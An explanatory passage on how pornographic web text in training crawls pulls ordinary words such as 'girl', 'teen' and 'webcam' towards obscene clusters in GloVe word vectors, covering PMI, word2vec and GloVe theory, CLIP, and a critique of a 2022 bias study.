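# How ordinary words such as "girl", "teen" and "webcam" acquire sexual meanings in AI trained on web text

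## How AI systems learn word meanings from web text

Word vectors are lists of numbers that stand for words, and computers learn them from large collections of text. Stanford University researchers publicly released GloVe, one of the most widely used sets, in 2014. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) took a thousand common GloVe words that lie closer to words for women than to words for men, and had a program sort them into groups of related terms. The program put "girl", "teen", "webcam", "movies" and "pics" in a group of obscene words.

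None of these five words is obscene. The program that produced the vectors had only text to work from, in this case 840 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) from web pages. It contained no list of rude words, and nobody at Stanford marked these five as obscene. The explanation for why "webcam" ended up beside slurs therefore lies in that text and in the method that turns text into numbers.

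### Meaning from neighbouring words

The method rests on an old observation in linguistics: words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace this "distributional hypothesis" to Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s. These linguists noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up near the same words, "eye" and "examined" among them. The same reasoning works for a human reader. Someone who has never met the word "ongchoi" reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it is superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces. Spinach and chard keep the same company, so ongchoi is probably a leafy green. (It is; another English name for it is water spinach.)

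A computer can do something similar by counting. It takes every occurrence of a word in a collection of text, looks at, say, the four words on either side, and records which words turn up there. The appearance of two words near each other is a co-occurrence. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | near "pie" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,670 |
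| information | 5 | 3,325 |

Each row is a word vector with only two columns. A real vector of this kind has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands. Two-column vectors can be drawn as arrows on graph paper. The arrow for "cherry" runs almost flat along the "pie" axis, while the arrows for "digital" and "information" point almost straight up the "computer" axis.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

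cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂) / (|v| × |w|)

Here |v| is the length of the arrow, √(v₁² + v₂²), and vectors with more numbers add more terms to each sum. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For "digital" and "information", the top of the fraction is 5 × 5 + 1,670 × 3,325, or 5,552,775. The product of the two lengths is almost the same, so the cosine rounds to 1. For "cherry" and "information", the top is only 8,860 and the bottom is about 1.47 million, which gives 0.006. Common words have long arrows, so without dividing by length, a very frequent word would look similar to almost everything.

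This arithmetic uses counts of words, not observations of fruit or machines. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) point out in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* that GloVe has no direct experience of the world, only statistics about which words occur together. The arithmetic also doesn't distinguish between sources, so a caption under a pornographic video adds to the same counts as a sentence in an encyclopaedia.

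A program finds a word's nearest neighbours by computing the cosine between that word's vector and every other word's vector, then sorting the results. The Stanford NLP Group, which publishes GloVe, lists the neighbours of "frog". The first four are "frogs", "toad", "litoria" (a genus of frogs) and "leptodactylidae" (a family of frogs), and "lizard" is a little further down.

Words can be close in this sense without having similar meanings. Coffee is nothing like a cup, but the two words appear in the same settings, and Jurafsky and Martin call such pairs related rather than similar. The width of the counting window affects which kind of closeness dominates. The nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, are other fictional schools when the window is two words on each side, but "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" when it is five. GloVe normally uses ten on each side. So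 when "girl" appears among obscene words, it is more likely that the words share a topic or a type of web page than that they are synonyms.

A clustering algorithm sorts many words at once into groups with similar vectors, whereas a list of neighbours covers only one word. In the common k-means method, a researcher chooses the number of groups and the program places that many centre points among the vectors. It assigns each word to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its words, and repeats these two steps until the words stop changing groups. Every word is put in a group, even if it fits none of them well. People then read the finished lists and choose the labels, and a label such as "obscene" may suit a group as a whole without suiting every word in it.

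### Common Crawl, GloVe and fastText

The GloVe vectors in the opening example were trained on text from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose software moves through the web saving pages. The resulting public archive is also called Common Crawl. *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (2018) puts the text of a single crawl, from May 2017, at roughly 24 terabytes. The archive is unselective. ConceptNet's 2017 programming tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, says it contains "lots of unsavory sites" and about 20 copies of Urban Dictionary, a slang dictionary written by its users.

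Raw counts from so much text produce unwieldy vectors that are very long and mostly zeros. GloVe and fastText, another well-known set of word vectors, compress the same information into a few hundred numbers per word.

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, began with one large table of co-occurrences for the whole collection. Nearer neighbours counted for more: a word d places away added 1/d to the total, so an adjacent word added 1 and a word ten places off added 0.1. A program then searched for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

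wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ = log Xᵢⱼ

In this equation, Xᵢⱼ is the table's entry for words i and j. The vector wᵢ stands for word i, w̃ⱼ stands for word j in its role as a neighbour, and the dot means the sum of products from the top of the cosine formula. The two b terms, one for each word, adjust for differences in how common the words are. Pairs with an entry below 100 carry less weight in the search, and pairs that never occur together carry none.

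The method uses the logarithm because ratios of counts are more informative than the counts themselves. "Solid" is about nine times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", whereas "fashion" is about equally rare near both and so doesn't help distinguish them.

Two words with similar rows in the table have to satisfy nearly the same equations, so the search gives them similar vectors. If "webcam" and an obscene word often occur near many of the same words, their vectors will end up close together even if the two never appear side by side.

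Pennington and colleagues trained one version of GloVe on 42 billion tokens of Common Crawl and another on 840 billion. The larger version has a vocabulary of about 2.2 million entries and keeps capital letters, so "Teen" and "teen" have separate vectors.

FastText learns word vectors by predicting words instead of counting them. In *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017) had a program go through the text and predict each word from the average of the vectors of the words around it. After each prediction, the program adjusts the vectors slightly so that the real word scores higher and ten randomly drawn words score lower. FastText can also build a word's vector partly from fragments of three to six letters, so "webcam" and "webcams" share most of their fragments. Pennington and colleagues argue that counting and predicting both draw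 on the same co-occurrence statistics. The choice between them does little to explain which words "webcam" is associated with.

Text preparation may matter more. Mikolov and colleagues used the May 2017 crawl, which contained 630 billion words after they removed duplicate sentences. They kept English pages, discarded low-quality text, and found that removing duplicates made the vectors noticeably better. Pennington and colleagues don't describe removing duplicates for GloVe. Without that step, a caption copied across a thousand pages would count a thousand times instead of once. Neither team describes removing pornography.

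Few users of these vectors ever looked at the web pages they were built from. The ConceptNet tutorial describes what was then ordinary practice. A developer who wants software to tell favourable comments from unfavourable ones downloads GloVe, looks up the vectors for a list of positive and negative words, and trains a simple classifier on them. The developer then scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its words, so any associations in the vectors carry over into the product.

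### Static vectors and contextual models

GloVe and fastText both produce static vectors, meaning that each word gets one list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence. The vector for "mouse" blends the rodent and the computer device, and the more common use counts for more. Likewise, "webcam" has the same vector in an office-supplies catalogue as on a pornographic site.

A contextual model computes a new vector for a word in each sentence. Language models work this way, from BERT, which Google released in 2018, to the systems behind today's chat assistants. The model starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, then passes the vectors through many layers of calculation, each of which revises a word's vector based on the words around it. By the last layer, the "mouse" that ate the cheese and the "mouse" that needs a battery have different vectors. A contextual model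 can therefore distinguish the two kinds of webcam if the sentence contains enough clues, but a prompt of one or two words contains very few.

Contextual models now handle most of the AI work that people see, including chat, translation and the reading of prompts in image generators. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) lists static vectors as still valuable in settings with few resources, in software that must run on little computing power, and in research that needs a model simple enough to interpret. Bias research belongs to the last category, because a static vector is a fairly direct summary of the text that produced it. *Speech and Language Processing (3rd ed. draft)* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, still covers word vectors before neural networks and the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

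The move from static to contextual word vectors changed the method much more than the source of text. According to *CCNet* (2019), one team prepared Common Crawl text for training word vectors, and another team then trained a BERT-like model on text prepared the same way. New static vectors also draw on Common Crawl. For one of their two new sets, Carlson and colleagues used about 220 billion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of training text. Roughly two thirds of those tokens came from Common Crawl, either directly or through C4, a cleaned-up subset of it. Nearly all the rest came from Reddit posts.

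A finding about GloVe does not necessarily apply to a chat assistant. The assistant separates uses of a word that GloVe merges, and after it has learned from web text, its makers usually train it further on selected examples of good answers.

### What counts as a sexualised association

A sexualised association is a measurable link in a model between a word whose main meaning is not sexual and sexual or obscene words or images. Researchers can measure it in static word vectors by computing the cosine similarity between them. For a language model, they can examine the text it produces after a neutral prompt, and for an image generator, the share of sexual pictures among the results. The link is always a matter of degree, and a single number means little without a comparison, such as "girl" with "boy" or "webcam" with "printer".

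Some words have vectors close to those of obscene words because one of their established senses is sexual. "Escort", which is in the same GloVe group as "webcam", can mean a person who provides sexual services for money, and a vector that left this out would describe English less accurately. The problem, if there is one, is that the same vector also has to represent other senses, such as an escort who accompanies a visiting minister.

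People also change how they use words. "Mouse" acquired its computer sense within living memory, and Carlson and colleagues give shifts in the meaning of existing words since 2014 as one reason for training new vectors. Evidence of such changes has to come from texts of different dates or from speakers, because a single set of vectors, made from one collection at one time, cannot show them.

A model can link a word to sexual content even if the word has no sexual sense and its use has not changed. For example, "webcam" ordinarily means a camera. If a large enough share of the pages that mention webcams is pornographic, the word's vector will move towards obscene words even though its ordinary meaning stays the same. A different selection of pages from the same year and in the same language would produce a different vector.

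Caliskan and colleagues write in their 2022 study that the non-sexual words "have acquired sexual and obscene features due to the contexts in which they occur". This accurately describes the words' vectors, but it could be mistaken for a claim about English. That claim would need other evidence, because the researchers grouped the words using one finished set of vectors and had no access to the text they were trained on.

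"Teen" is harder to classify than "escort" or "webcam". On a pornographic site it can be the name of a category, which is arguably a specialised use that a dictionary might reasonably record. The word's vector mixes this use with the everyday word for a fifteen-year-old, and cosine similarity cannot separate the two. Telling them apart requires looking at the pages themselves.

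## Theory: why a small share of pornographic text can shift a word

A word's vector can move towards those of obscene words even if nearly all uses of the word are innocent. Methods such as GloVe in effect compare how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Explicit words are rare in most writing, so "girl" and "nude" would seldom occur together by chance. A modest number of pornographic pages can make them occur together many times more often than that.

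### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, puts a number on this comparison. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, credit Church and Hanks with introducing it to language research, and compute it from counts:

PMI(w, c) = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ]

A pair is a word and one of the words near it. |D| is the total number of pairs, #(w, c) is the number that join w to c, and #(w) and #(c) are the numbers of pairs that contain w and c respectively. If words were arranged at random, w and c would form about #(w) × #(c) / |D| pairs, so the expression in brackets is the actual number divided by the expected one. With base-2 logarithms, a PMI of 0 means that the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and each additional point means they do so twice as often.

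Here is an invented example. A collection contains 1,000,000 pairs, of which 1,000 involve "nude". "Girl" and "boy" have 2,000 pairs each.

| | all pairs | pairs with "nude" | expected by chance | PMI (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| girl | 2,000 | 20 | 2 | 3.3 |
| boy | 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

One in every thousand word pairs includes "nude", so by chance "boy" and "girl" would each have two such pairs. "Boy" does have two, but "girl" has twenty, ten times the number expected by chance. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is about 3.3 for "girl" and 0 for "boy".

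Yet 99% of the pairs for "girl" have nothing to do with "nude". They could all come from school newsletters and the score would be the same. Ordinary uses lower the PMI only by making "girl" more common overall, and that is slow work: bringing the score down to 0 would take about 18,000 more ordinary pairs, nine times as many as "girl" has now. (The numbers are not an estimate of how much pornography the web contains.)

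### Removing the pages

One possible remedy is to delete the pornographic pages. Suppose this removes 19 of the 20 pairs of "girl" with "nude", and 900 of the 1,000 pairs in total that include "nude". For simplicity, assume the other totals stay fixed.

The PMI for "girl" falls only from 3.3 to 2.3. "Nude" is now a tenth as common, so the number of pairs expected by chance is 2,000 × 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.2. The one surviving pair is five times that, and log₂ 5 is 2.3. The deletion removed 95% of the pairs of "girl" and "nude", but it also removed 90% of all pairs with "nude". The change in PMI depends on the ratio of the shares that remain, 5% to 10%, and halving the ratio of observed to expected pairs lowers PMI by only 1. Real filters may remove text in different proportions.

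However, a score that depends on one surviving pair is unreliable. With one of its two pairs left, "boy" would now also score 2.3. With both left, it would score 3.3 and look more sexualised than "girl". With neither left, its PMI would be minus infinity.

*On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to measure this uncertainty. The difference between two words' PMIs is the logarithm of a ratio, here how many times as likely "nude" is near "girl" as near "boy". In natural logarithms, its standard error is roughly √(1/f₁ + 1/f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times "nude" is paired with "girl" and with "boy". With the original counts of 20 and 2, the estimated ratio is 10 and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 43. With one pair each, the interval runs from one sixteenth to 16, which is too wide to rule out almost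 any plausible ratio.

The formula is unreliable at such small counts. It also treats every pair as independent evidence, even when the pairs come from copied captions. Larger counts support firmer conclusions. In English Wikipedia, Valentini and colleagues found that most of the occupations they tested lean significantly towards one gender, and that "nurse" is 3.7 times as likely to appear near words for women as near words for men.

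### From PMI to word vectors

Levy and Goldberg connected this to word vectors by analysing word2vec, a popular program for learning them, specifically its skip-gram method with negative sampling. This method goes through a text one pair of neighbouring words at a time. For each pair, it adjusts the two words' vectors to raise their dot product. It then draws k random words as false neighbours and adjusts the vectors to lower the first word's dot product with each of them.

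In the invented example, with k set to 5, "girl" and "nude" get 20 upward adjustments from real pairs. Random draws produce the combination about 5 × 2 = 10 times, and each of these pushes downwards. Upward pushes weaken as the dot product x grows, while downward pushes strengthen, and the two balance where eˣ = 20/10. So x settles at 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. For "boy" and "nude" the balance is 2 against 10, which gives −1.61. The general solution is

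w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Levy and Goldberg proved that word2vec's training procedure implicitly factorises a matrix of shifted pointwise mutual information (PMI) values, although nobody built PMI into it. The matrix is a huge table with a row for every word, a column for every neighbour and a shifted PMI in each cell. Training fits short vectors so that their dot products reproduce the values in the table.

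The proof assumes vectors long enough to reproduce every cell exactly, but the vectors used in practice are far too short. In a test on Wikipedia with vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers for 189,533 words, training ended 6% to 39% short of the best possible score, depending on the length and on k. The method allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones.

Another gap is that the theorem relates a word's vector to the separate vector that a second word has as a neighbour, while researchers usually compare two ordinary word vectors by cosine. Words with similar rows in the table should get similar vectors, and in practice they do, but Levy and Goldberg wrote that they knew of no formal proof. Their theorem also doesn't cover the fastText vectors described earlier, which came from a variant that predicts a word from the average of its neighbours.

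GloVe reaches much the same place by a different route. To make the equation given earlier hold as nearly as possible, its training minimises the total

J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

over all pairs of words i and j. The weight f(x) is (x/100)^¾ for counts below 100 and 1 for the rest. If each b term settled at the logarithm of its word's total count, the dot product would have to supply what was left, which is PMI minus a constant. That "if" is a conjecture about what happens in practice, as Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) point out in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*.

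GloVe gives a count of 20 a weight of 0.30 and a count of 1 a weight of 0.03, so a single surviving co-occurrence has little effect, whereas PMI does not discount it. Pennington and colleagues designed it this way because rare co-occurrences are noisy, though they chose the exponent ¾ only because it worked. Pairs that never co-occur get no weight, so deleting the last page where "girl" occurs near "nude" would not push their GloVe vectors apart, and their positions would depend on the other words they occur with. In skip-gram, the random draws would keep pushing the pair apart.

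Word vectors also reflect how often words appear, regardless of what the text says. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, randomly shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia, which destroys every real association but keeps each word's frequency. In GloVe vectors trained on the shuffled text, rare words were still closer to words for women, and common words closer to words for men. PMI showed no clear trend of this kind. A GloVe score that ties a rare word to women may therefore partly reflect the word's rarity. However, training on shuffled text would not group obscene words together, because shuffling removes the topics that connect them.

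### One vector for several senses

PMI describes one pair of words at a time. A static vector has to represent every use of a word at once, and Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, tested how the uses combine. They picked two words at random, treated every occurrence of either as one made-up word, and computed a vector for it from Wikipedia. The new vector lay very close to the plane containing the two old ones, with an average cosine of 0.97. In other words,

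v(new) ≈ α v₁ + β v₂

where v₁ belongs to the more frequent word. By the same reasoning, the vector for "tie" should be roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the garment, the drawn match and the act of fastening would have if they were separate words.

In the experiment, the more common word's weight, α, stayed near 1. The rarer word's weight, β, shrank only with the logarithm of that word's frequency, though with plenty of scatter. A derivation based on PMI gives β ≈ 1 − c × log(1 + 1/r), where r is the rarer word's frequency divided by the more common word's and c is a small constant. For a sense a hundred times rarer than the main one, the logarithm is about 4.6, so if c were 0.1, the rare sense would still have a weight of 0.54.

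The final version of the paper, from 2018, contains a theorem that gives simpler weights under different assumptions. Senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times get weights of f₁/(f₁ + f₂) and f₂/(f₁ + f₂), so a sense with 1% of the uses gets 1% of the weight. For a word with a small pornographic share, the two rules give very different weights. The sum is better supported than any particular set of weights.

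The PMI derivation assumes that the two senses are unrelated and share almost no neighbours. "Escort" comes fairly close to meeting this assumption, but "teen" does not, since both its uses refer to age. "Webcam" names the same device on a pornographic page as in an office. But Arora and colleagues allow a sense to be defined by its neighbouring words alone, so that "paint" has different senses in "paint the wall" and "paint a mural". By that standard, "webcam" has a pornographic sense whether or not a dictionary lists one.

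If a word's vector is a sum, it may be possible to separate its parts. Arora and colleagues used a program to find about 2,000 recurring topics in the vectors and express each word as a combination of at most five. For "tie", it found clothing, league seasons, goalless matches and electrical wiring. It also incorrectly found opera, and they report that the last topic or two are often wrong. In a test of picking a word's true senses from a list, the method did about as well as non-native English speakers. Applied to "teen", it could in principle reveal a pornographic component that a single cosine does not show.

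### When training amplifies an association

Everything above treats training as a copying process with some error. An association in the vectors could also be stronger than the one in the text, and Ethayarajh and colleagues worked out when this can happen. They measure how strongly a word w leans towards x rather than y by taking the dot product of w with the direction that leads from y to x. For skip-gram vectors that reproduce the PMI table perfectly, they proved that

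association = C × log [ p(w | x) / p(w | y) ]

Here p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x, and C depends on x, y and the model. If w is "nude", x is "girl" and y is "boy", the ratio in the invented example is 10. Perfect training therefore doesn't amplify associations, and any exaggeration in the vectors must come from imperfect reproduction, such as squeezing a vast table into a few hundred numbers per word.

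The proof goes no further than that. To see what imperfect training does, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and compared each word's lean towards women or men in the text with its lean in the vectors:

| | average lean in the text | average lean in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 164 words with a gender by definition, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
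| 200 randomly chosen neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training roughly doubled how strongly gendered and stereotyped words leaned towards one gender, and did not change neutral words. The effect varied a good deal between words. The lean of "nurse" towards women rose from 0.19 to 1.05, while "doctor", which also leaned slightly towards women in this text, became more neutral.

Their explanation is that when vectors are too short to keep every detail, words that share neighbours end up closer together than is justified by how often they appear together. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. If it is right, "girl" could end up closer to obscene words than its appearances alongside them justify, because pornographic captions surround all of them with the same words, such as "free", "pics" and "videos".

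That last step is conjecture. The experiment measured gender in an encyclopaedia, not sexual content in a web crawl, and the comparison relies on estimates of two constants in the formula. The gendered and stereotyped words also came from lists of analogies that earlier researchers had generated with word vectors, so words whose gender associations are exaggerated by vectors may be over-represented. This problem affects the finding for neutral words less, and that finding counts against any claim that training sexualises the whole vocabulary.

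### Short prompts and full sentences

None of these proofs covers contextual models. The argument can be extended to them informally with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

odds after the clues = odds before the clues × strength of each clue

The model's prior is the odds it gives each meaning before it sees any clues. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in five uses of "webcam" in the training text is pornographic, so the prior odds of the pornographic reading are 1 to 4. A user then writes, "The office ordered a webcam for staff meetings." If "office", "staff" and "meetings" are each ten times as common around ordinary uses of "webcam", the odds drop to 1 in 4,000. If the whole prompt is "webcam", there are no clues and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

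A short prompt can also make matters worse. If "girl" is five times as common beside "webcam" in pornographic text as in other text, the prompt "webcam girl" turns odds of 1 to 4 into 5 to 4, or a probability of 56%. Neither word is sexual. (The calculation treats clues as independent of each other, which words in a sentence never quite are.)

Language models probably do not follow this arithmetic closely. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked models to predict biased coins. The models often started with skewed priors but updated in a broadly Bayesian way when given enough example flips. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, also found poorly calibrated priors, and found that models tend to discount older evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that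 models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on information in a prompt.

The argument requires only that context can override the prior and that the prior matters more when context is missing, which is a much weaker requirement than Bayes' rule. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for automated scientific discovery, reports a test that fits the first condition. Once the prompt contained experimental evidence, the model's strong prior had no effect on its answer. It gave a probability of 0.51, whereas properly combining the prior with the evidence would have given 0.74. The coin experiments fit the second condition, since the skewed priors showed most clearly before the models had seen any flips.

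Still, word senses may behave differently from coins and scientific hypotheses, so the short-prompt argument remains a conjecture until someone tests it on words such as "webcam". The prior also depends on more than the share of pornographic uses in the training text, because the further training that most chat assistants receive can change it a great deal.

### Matching images to captions

PMI also appears in the mathematics of image-text models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures and their captions. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a vector and another that does the same for a caption. For each batch of N pictures and their N captions, training adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of each matching pair and lower the similarity of the N² − N mismatched pairs. The mismatched pairs serve the same purpose as randomly drawn neighbours in word2vec.

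Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, set out the corresponding theorem, which goes back to earlier work. The similarity that minimises CLIP's training loss is

similarity(image, caption) = PMI(image, caption) + a constant

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the same optimum for both common forms of this kind of training. Rare material therefore has the same effect with pictures as with words. If 1% of the pictures captioned "girl" were sexual, against 0.1% of all pictures, sexual pictures would have that caption ten times as often as chance predicts, for a PMI of 3.3, even though 99 out of 100 pictures captioned "girl" were not sexual.

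As with word2vec, the proof describes an ideal that real models may not reach. Uesaka and colleagues note that training can stop short of the best solution and that one vector per picture may be too simple to express it. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey, reports that vectors of d numbers cannot represent the PMI table exactly once its rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in it, exceeds d + 1. The theorem also concerns whole captions, so applying it to the single word "girl", as in the example above, is informal.

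Experiments in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) give that step some support. Qu and Xie computed PMI for pairs of words in the captions of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-caption pairs from Common Crawl. They then generated 200,000 test pictures, each showing a familiar object with a second thing, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Larger models trained on the same captions barely narrowed the gap, from 14.8 points to 13.4.

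Those pictures tested object recognition, not sexual content. But they do show that the combination of words in captions affects what the model recognises in a picture, even when each word is common on its own.

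## Tests on published word vectors

Caliskan and colleagues found "girl" and "webcam" among obscene words while studying gender. They scored how strongly common words are associated with women or men, then sorted the words on each side into eleven groups. They did not start with a list of sexual words, but two of the female groups were largely sexual, while none of the male groups were.

### The gender score

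The score is SC-WEAT, short for Single-Category Word Embedding Association Test. It uses two lists of eight reference words:

- women: female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter, sister
- men: male, he, him, his, man, boy, son, brother

A program computes the cosine between the word under test and each of the sixteen, and then

score = (average cosine with the women's list − average cosine with the men's list) / standard deviation of all sixteen cosines

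The score can range from −2 to 2, and a positive score means the word lies closer to the women's list. By a rule of thumb from psychology, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Because the difference between a word's two averages is divided by the standard deviation, the score reflects how consistently the word leans toward one list. A word with a very small lean can therefore score high. Suppose a word has an average cosine of 0.30 with the women's list and 0.20 with the men's, and the standard deviation is 0.10. Its score is 1. A word with averages of 0.03 and 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 also scores 1, although it is barely related to either list.

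The formula also measures only how much closer a word lies to words like "she" than to words like "he", so a high score for "webcam" doesn't show that the word is sexualised. The evidence for that comes entirely from the later sorting of words into groups.

SC-WEAT is a one-word version of WEAT, which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues introduced in 2016. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words. WEAT compares two sets of target words, X and Y, using two sets of reference words, A and B:

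s(w) = average cosine of w with A − average cosine of w with B

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

GloVe scored 1.50 with flowers and insects as targets and pleasant and unpleasant words as references. The original experiment, on 32 people, produced a score of 1.35. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warned against comparing the two numbers directly, because the WEAT formula uses the spread between words rather than between people.

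WEAT computes its p-value by reshuffling the target words between X and Y many times and counting how often a random split produces a bigger difference than the real one. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains that this extra step is needed because the effect size alone could be an artefact of how the vectors happen to be distributed.

### Where the words ended up

Caliskan and colleagues made two lists of GloVe words with p-values below 0.05. One held the 1,000 most frequent words with a score of at least 0.50, and the other held the 1,000 most frequent with a score of −0.50 or lower. They used k-means to sort each list into eleven groups. They chose that number by the elbow method, which means adding groups until another one no longer makes them noticeably tighter, and read the words in each group to check that it had a recognisable theme.

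The male groups include sports, war and violence, engineering, big tech, and God and religion. The female groups include kitchen words, fashion, beauty, female names, and health and relationships. The two sexual groups, labelled "obscene adult material" and "sexual profanities", contain 67 and 40 words, together about a tenth of the female list.

The obscene group includes "girl", "girls", "teen", "teens", "movies", "pics", "gallery", "webcam", "blonde" and "mature" alongside explicit words. "Woman", "women", "mother" and "lady" are in the health and relationships group, with "nurse", "pregnancy" and "cancer". "Breast" is there too, presumably because of breast cancer, while "breasts" is in the obscene group. Two forms of the same word can evidently end up in different groups.

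Capital letters show this even more clearly. This version of GloVe has separate vectors for "Mom" and "mom", and nearly every group consists almost entirely of one kind or the other:

| | in lower case | with a capital |
|---|---|---|
| girl | obscene adult material | sexual profanities |
| teen | obscene adult material | sexual profanities |
| movies | obscene adult material | sexual profanities |
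| mom | health and relationships | sexual profanities |
| her | health and relationships | sexual profanities |
| cute | beauty and appearance | sexual profanities |
| pictures | celebrities and modelling | sexual profanities |
| women | health and relationships | web article titles |
| sister | health and relationships | female names |

Caliskan and colleagues suggest that capitalised words come more often from the titles and headers of web pages, and lower-case words more often from the body. If so, "Mom" got its associations from titles and labels on pornographic sites, while "mom" mostly reflects people writing about their families. Both vectors come from the same crawl, so a change in English over time cannot explain the difference between them.

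However, the distance between "Mom" and "mom" partly reflects the program's tendency to sort words by capitalisation. The health and relationships group contains hardly any capitalised words, so "Mom" had no real capitalised family group to join. It could still have gone with "Mommy" and "Mama", which are among the female names, so its absence from that group is informative.

"Girl" and "teen" don't have this problem. "Girl", "girls", "Girl" and "Girls" each have their own vector, and all four are in the two sexual groups, as are the vectors for the four forms of "teen". The sorting could misplace one word by accident, but probably not eight related ones.

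Words associated with race also appear in the sexual groups. "Asian" is in one of them (the obscene group according to the study's text, the profanities according to its appendix), and "ebony" is in both, capitalized in one and lower-case in the other. Caliskan and colleagues call the placement of "Asian" intersectional bias, which is bias based on a combination of traits, here race and gender. "Ebony" is the name of a dark wood, but pornographic sites use it as a label for Black women. "Asian" is nearly always capitalized, so there is no lower-case form to compare it with to check whether page titles are responsible for its placement.

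### Problems with the design

The study shows that "girl" is grouped with obscene words among the female-leaning words, but it doesn't compare "girl" directly with "boy", so it doesn't show how much further "girl" has shifted towards sexual meanings. "Boy" is in none of the 22 groups, and neither are "daughter" and "female". "Boy" is probably missing because it shares so many neighbours with "girl" that its lean towards men was too weak to qualify.

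"Girl" is also one of the sixteen reference words. The cosine of any vector with itself is 1, so unless the program skipped that comparison, it raised the score for "girl". If "girl" had the same cosine, c, with all fifteen other words, the two averages would differ by (1 − c)/8 and the standard deviation would be about (1 − c)/4. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of about 0.5, the threshold for joining the list, whatever the value of c.

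A word that is close to "girl" and equally distant from the other fifteen also scores about 0.5. If pornography has moved "girl" closer to "webcam" and to obscene words, those words will score as more female for that reason alone.

Judging by the p-value, "webcam" is probably associated with several of the female words, not only "girl". If Caliskan and colleagues calculated the p-value in the usual way, by reshuffling the sixteen words between the two lists, half of all reshufflings would produce a score as high as one that depended on "girl" alone. A word would typically need a score of about 0.85 to pass the significance test. Repeating the analysis with "mother", for example, in place of "girl" would settle the question with little work.

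Choosing words by gender before sorting them creates a different problem. The program did not process the rest of the vocabulary, so it could group "girl" only with other female-leaning words. A sexual word that people use equally for men and women would be on neither list.

The words on the male list are also more common. Among the 10,000 most frequent words in GloVe, 2,686 score above 0.50 towards men and only 1,229 towards women, so the male list filled up sooner and the female list includes rarer words. Explicit words are fairly rare in most writing, which made them more likely to appear on the female list. This may explain part of the difference in explicit words between the two lists, but probably not all of it, since those words also had to be strongly associated with women to qualify.

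K-means assigns every word to a cluster, and some words plainly don't fit where they are placed. The sexual profanity cluster includes "00" and "Huge", "vampire" is in the health and relationships cluster, and "triangle" is in the one for celebrities and modelling. The placement of "webcam", which appears in only one form, is therefore weaker evidence than the placement of the whole family of "girl" words.

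Finally, Caliskan and colleagues report groups only for GloVe, although they tested fastText in most other parts of the study. Gender associations were somewhat weaker in fastText, where 65% of the 1,000 most frequent words were closer to men's words than to women's, compared with 77% in GloVe. FastText's makers removed duplicate sentences and GloVe's apparently did not, so grouping fastText's words too could have shown whether copied captions affect the groups.

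### Too much pornography, or male dominance of language?

Caliskan and colleagues read the sexual groups as a sign of male dominance in language and culture, in which the identity of girls and women is "created by male desires and preferences". This would be historical bias, which is prejudice in the society that wrote the text and would remain even in a fair sample. A simpler explanation is representation bias, where the crawl contains too much of one kind of text, in this case pornography.

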